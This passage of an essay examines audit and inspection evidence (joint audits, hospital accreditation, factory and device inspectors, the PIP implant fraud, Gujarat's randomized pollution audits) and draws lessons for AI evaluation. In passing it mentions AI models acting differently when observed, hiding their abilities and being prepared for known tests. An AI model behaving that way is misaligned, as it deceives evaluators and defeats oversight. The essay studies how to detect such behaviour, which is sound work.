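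More recent evidence is more favorable to joint audits. Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, studied a large sample of European companies and found that the higher fees in France were associated with lower audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. They attribute the higher fees to extra effort and better quality. They also used going-concern opinions to measure quality, and I would give that part less weight because of Aobdia's finding. French companies differ from others in many ways besides having two auditors, so I think the study justifies reopening the question but doesn't settle it.

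Hoos and colleagues (2019, as described by Dijkgraaf and colleagues) tested one of the main arguments for joint audits more directly, in an experiment with Dutch auditors. They asked senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some expected a joint auditor to review their work, some expected a review within their own firm, and some expected none. Those who expected an internal review were the most sceptical about the company, and those who expected a joint auditor's review were the least. Sharing the blame for a mistake may have made them less careful. As in the checklist experiments, the auditors judged a case on paper rather than in a real audit.

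Researchers also disagree about which pairs of firms work best. Some French evidence favours two Big Four firms, while other studies favour one large firm and one smaller one. Marmousez, who found better quality in mixed pairs, suggested that two Big Four firms trust each other's work too readily because their methods and reputations are similar. Theoretical models predict the opposite. Both effects could be real, since a different partner may find problems that a similar one would miss, but may also do less work.

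### Which errors each kind of uniformity helps with

Shared rules within a firm probably help most with honest mistakes, because they leave fewer decisions to tired or inexperienced staff, though none of these studies measured that benefit directly. The rules help less when the firm itself has misunderstood something, since all its clients may then repeat the mistake and an outsider has to find it. A common standard of evidence, enforced by inspectors, helped with auditors who had not done enough work to justify their opinions. For fraud, the two experiments suggest that standard checklists and programmes can do harm when they replace an auditor's own thinking. Joint audits might have brought in a different way of thinking, but most of the evidence comes from arrangements in which the firms divided the detailed work.

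AI evaluators face similar kinds of error. A faulty scoring program is an honest mistake that common procedures should help catch. Hiding a model's ability, whether the model or its developer does it, is closer to fraud, as is preparing a model for a known test. An inspector could require every evaluator to show how much evidence supports a finding of "no dangerous ability", without telling them all where to look. If a regulator wants two evaluators to check a model for concealed behaviour, it should have both examine the same risk. Assigning hacking to one and biological weapons to the other would save money, but only one evaluator would check each risk.

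Evaluators could also write down what they suspect and how they would test it before opening a checklist, then use the list to see what they have forgotten. Neither checklist experiment tried this order. Researchers could test it by giving evaluators records from several models, some with a concealed flaw and some without. If evaluators who open the list last find more of the flaws than those who open it first, without wrongly flagging more of the harmless models, a standard could keep the same checklist and have evaluators open it last.

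## Accreditation and inspection: common criteria and the people who apply them

Two financial auditors can apply the same checklist differently, depending on who they are and who pays them. Accreditation and inspection offer better evidence of such differences, because thousands of organisations face the same criteria while the people who apply them vary. Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that an organisation is competent or meets set standards.

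### From a broad aim to a checklist

An accreditor has to turn an aim that nobody can check directly, such as keeping workers safe, into things a surveyor can see during a visit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes how one company does this when it audits factories for the brands that buy from them. Its auditors answer 28 yes-or-no questions on health and safety. Seven are about emergencies, including whether any exit is blocked or locked.

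An audit of a factory or an AI system can miss a danger in four ways. The criteria may leave it out, the auditor may visit on an unusually good day, the auditor may overlook it, or the auditor may notice it and have a reason not to report it. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. The exits and windows clearly violated the standard, so the criteria were not at fault.

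### Accredited hospitals and their patients

An American hospital must meet federal conditions to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It can pay a private accreditor to inspect it or have a state agency do so. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies surveyed. It covered about 4.2 million admissions of older patients in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery.

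| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-surveyed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Death, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Death, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmission, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmission, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the significance threshold that Lam and colleagues had set in advance. Patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did about as well as those accredited by other organizations.

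Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Mortality among medical patients was 0.4 percentage points lower with accreditation, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 0.8 points. The result missed the threshold for statistical significance because they had set a strict one to account for making several comparisons. If the difference is real and accreditation causes it, accreditation prevents four deaths per 1,000 medical patients.

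But the hospitals chose who would inspect them. About 93% of the state-surveyed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of Joint Commission hospitals, and 62% were rural, compared with 10%. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, location and patients' recorded illnesses, but could not adjust for everything. Hospitals with more money may be more likely to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is. Large hospitals may also receive patients who are sicker than their records show, which would have the opposite effect. Because the study included no uninspected hospitals, it cannot show what inspection itself achieves.

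Pellegrini (2019) argued that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and counted 135 favourable results among 170 published articles. That count is weak evidence if journals are more likely to publish favourable results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies that reported better outcomes for patients and five that did not. More recently, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a controlled comparison over time, a stronger design than a comparison at one moment. It found no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in deaths.

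Hospitals, like some AI models, seem to behave differently when observed, so inspectors may also see better care than patients usually get. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) looked at the weeks when the Joint Commission made surprise visits. Patients admitted in those weeks were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its usual level, according to the summary by Lam and colleagues.

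### What a second survey found

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) used to check accreditors by having state surveyors inspect some of the same facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection. The surveyors did not know what the accreditor had found. The table gives the 2019 results from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), with the last column calculated from them.

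| Type of facility | Surveyed twice | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor had missed it | CMS's "disparity rate" | Share of deficient facilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
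| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

The disparity rate divides the number of facilities where accreditors missed a serious deficiency by the number that the state re-surveyed, including those with no serious deficiency. Accreditors therefore look five times better at checking home health agencies than hospitals, although they missed the problem at 88% of the deficient facilities in both groups. Home health agencies had fewer serious deficiencies, mainly because they treat patients at home and have no wards for surveyors to inspect.

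The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Medicare* (2004), had already warned that this rate could hide an accreditor's poor performance. Between 2000 and 2002, state surveyors found serious deficiencies at 157 of 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. The Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those 157 hospitals (78%).

The Joint Commission replied that hospitals may correct what an accreditor finds before the state surveyors arrive. This could make the accreditor's miss rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 100 hospitals have a serious deficiency. The accreditor finds it at 60, and 50 of those correct it in time. The state then finds deficiencies at the other ten and at the 40 that the accreditor missed, so the accreditor seems to have missed 40 of 50 (80%) when it missed 40 of 100 (40%). Some deficiencies may also have appeared after the accreditor's visit.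 The figures in the last column of the table are therefore probably too high, but a second visit still found an unreported serious problem at 42 of 99 hospitals.

These misses are consistent with the similar death rates that Lam and colleagues found. State surveyors miss things too, and a locked fire exit doesn't affect the death rate until there is a fire. AI evaluation has the same problem, because a low rate of harm in everyday use is weak evidence about whether evaluators would catch a rare and catastrophic ability.

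In February 2024, CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* proposed making accreditors' work more uniform. Accreditors would adopt the wording of Medicare's own conditions as their minimum criteria, use survey methods comparable to the states', and put their surveyors through CMS's online training. They could still add stricter requirements. If the disparity rate then fell, accreditors might be finding more deficiencies, or their surveyors and the states' might have learned to overlook the same ones. To tell which, somebody would have to look for deficiencies in a different way.

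CMS has also been testing a replacement for the second survey. Observers accompany the accreditor's surveyors and score their work. An observer can see whether a surveyor follows the procedure, but doesn't search the hospital independently. Surveyors may also take more care when someone is watching. If CMS relies on observers alone, it will lose its best evidence of what accreditors miss.

### The same criteria with different inspectors

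To find out how much audit results depend on the auditors, Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. One company carried out all the audits, and the researchers counted only violations that its auditors interpret in the same way everywhere. They compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of previous audits, since factories tend to fix problems between visits.

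The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Teams reported 4% fewer when at least one member had audited the factory before. More experienced teams reported more, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. All-male teams reported the fewest violations. Mixed teams reported 7% more than all-male teams but did not differ significantly from all-female teams, so the study doesn't show that mixing men and women helps in itself.

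Short and colleagues had no independent record of conditions in the factories, so more reported violations might mean better detection or just stricter marking. They also counted violations without comparing which ones each team found. A new auditor who reports seven violations may have found the previous auditor's six and one more, or seven different ones. The second case would be much stronger evidence for changing auditors.

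*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used a more independent measure, product recalls. It followed American medical device plants for seven years and checked whether the results of 4,767 government inspections predicted later recalls. They predicted recalls well only when the investigator was visiting the plant for the first time, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit, and Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports a 57% increase after the third.

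Ball argues in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are a better measure than violations, since a plant with fewer violations may simply have improved. Siemsen suggests that plants may relax their standards when they know the investigator. Causation could also run the other way, if the regulator tends to send the same investigator back to plants it is worried about. The result for third visits is less certain than that for second visits, because the study's appendix lists only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits and 3,197 first visits.

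The two studies make a reasonable case for rotating inspectors under a common standard. Suppose a factory violates ten items on a checklist and any one auditor finds six. If the same auditor returns and looks in the same places, she will find the same six. A new auditor whose misses are independent of hers would find about two of the remaining four. Rotation is limited, though, because neither auditor will report a danger that the checklist leaves out unless she looks beyond it.

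Rotation would probably help AI evaluation most in work that requires human judgement, such as reading a model's transcripts, deciding why it failed a task, or searching for unexpected abilities, and least where a program runs the tasks and marks the answers.

### The PIP breast implants

Changing the inspector might have made little difference in one of Europe's best-known medical device frauds. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body, and it used the German company TÜV Rheinland. Notified bodies will also assess some biometric systems under the AI Act.

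EU law at the time required the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to examine the design documents, approve PIP's quality system, and visit periodically to check that PIP was following it. The law allowed surprise visits but did not require them. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

The approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before inspectors came. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold, and a laboratory could have identified the wrong gel in a finished implant.

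After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. An American inspector had visited the factory in 2000 and found serious faults in how PIP made a different product, implants filled with salt water. Those faults were a reason to look harder at the company, although they didn't reveal the fraud.

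The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that under the old law, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, though the company maintained that PIP had deceived it.

The rules had started to change by then. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits at least every three years and check whether a manufacturer's raw material purchases match its output. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required surprise audits at least every five years, with tests of product samples. It also generally barred lead auditors from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

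Of these changes, rotating auditors would probably have helped least at PIP, since a new auditor on an announced visit would have seen the same false paperwork. Surprise visits would have made the gel harder to hide, and testing the implants would have added a different method of checking. But manufacturers continued to choose and pay their notified bodies.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when this arrangement changes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The system had good safeguards on paper. The state certified the auditors, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

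In practice, many of the audit reports were false. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, usually less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so auditors had probably not taken some of the readings they reported. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

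The trial covered 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings on surprise visits. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

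Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant complying with the limits. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, especially those that had polluted the most.

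Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes except the accuracy bonus at the same time, so they could not determine how much each one contributed. In the factory audit study, audit teams reported only 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. But the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so few factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. The plants in Gujarat could shop around, so letting a plant choose its auditor may corrupt an audit more than having the plant pay for it.

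The trial is strong evidence that incentives can change what auditors report even when the method stays the same, since auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures. It cannot show that incentives matter more than variety of method, because the researchers did not vary the method. Gujarat already had a reliable way to measure smoke, but auditors didn't use it or didn't report what they found. Random assignment and central payment should similarly help if an AI evaluator plays down dangerous results to keep a client. They would not help if her test cannot reveal the danger, because she would then honestly report that she found nothing.

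A direct comparison of the effects of payment and test variety would need a trial that varied both. The developer would pay some AI evaluators and a central fund would pay the others. Within each group, half would use a standard test and half would choose their own. Researchers could plant flaws in the models, then count how many each evaluator found and how many she reported. Payment should mainly affect the gap between the two counts, and test variety should mainly affect how many flaws the evaluators find collectively.

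Regulators should be careful about copying Gujarat's accuracy bonus. An auditor whose smoke reading differed greatly from the back-check had probably got it wrong, but an AI evaluator who finds a better way to run a model may get a much higher score than a back-checker who uses the standard set-up. Under Gujarat's formula, she would look inaccurate and lose pay, so she would soon learn to use the standard set-up too. A regulator could avoid this by having back-checkers repeat the evaluator's own test from her records, and paying her for results they can reproduce.
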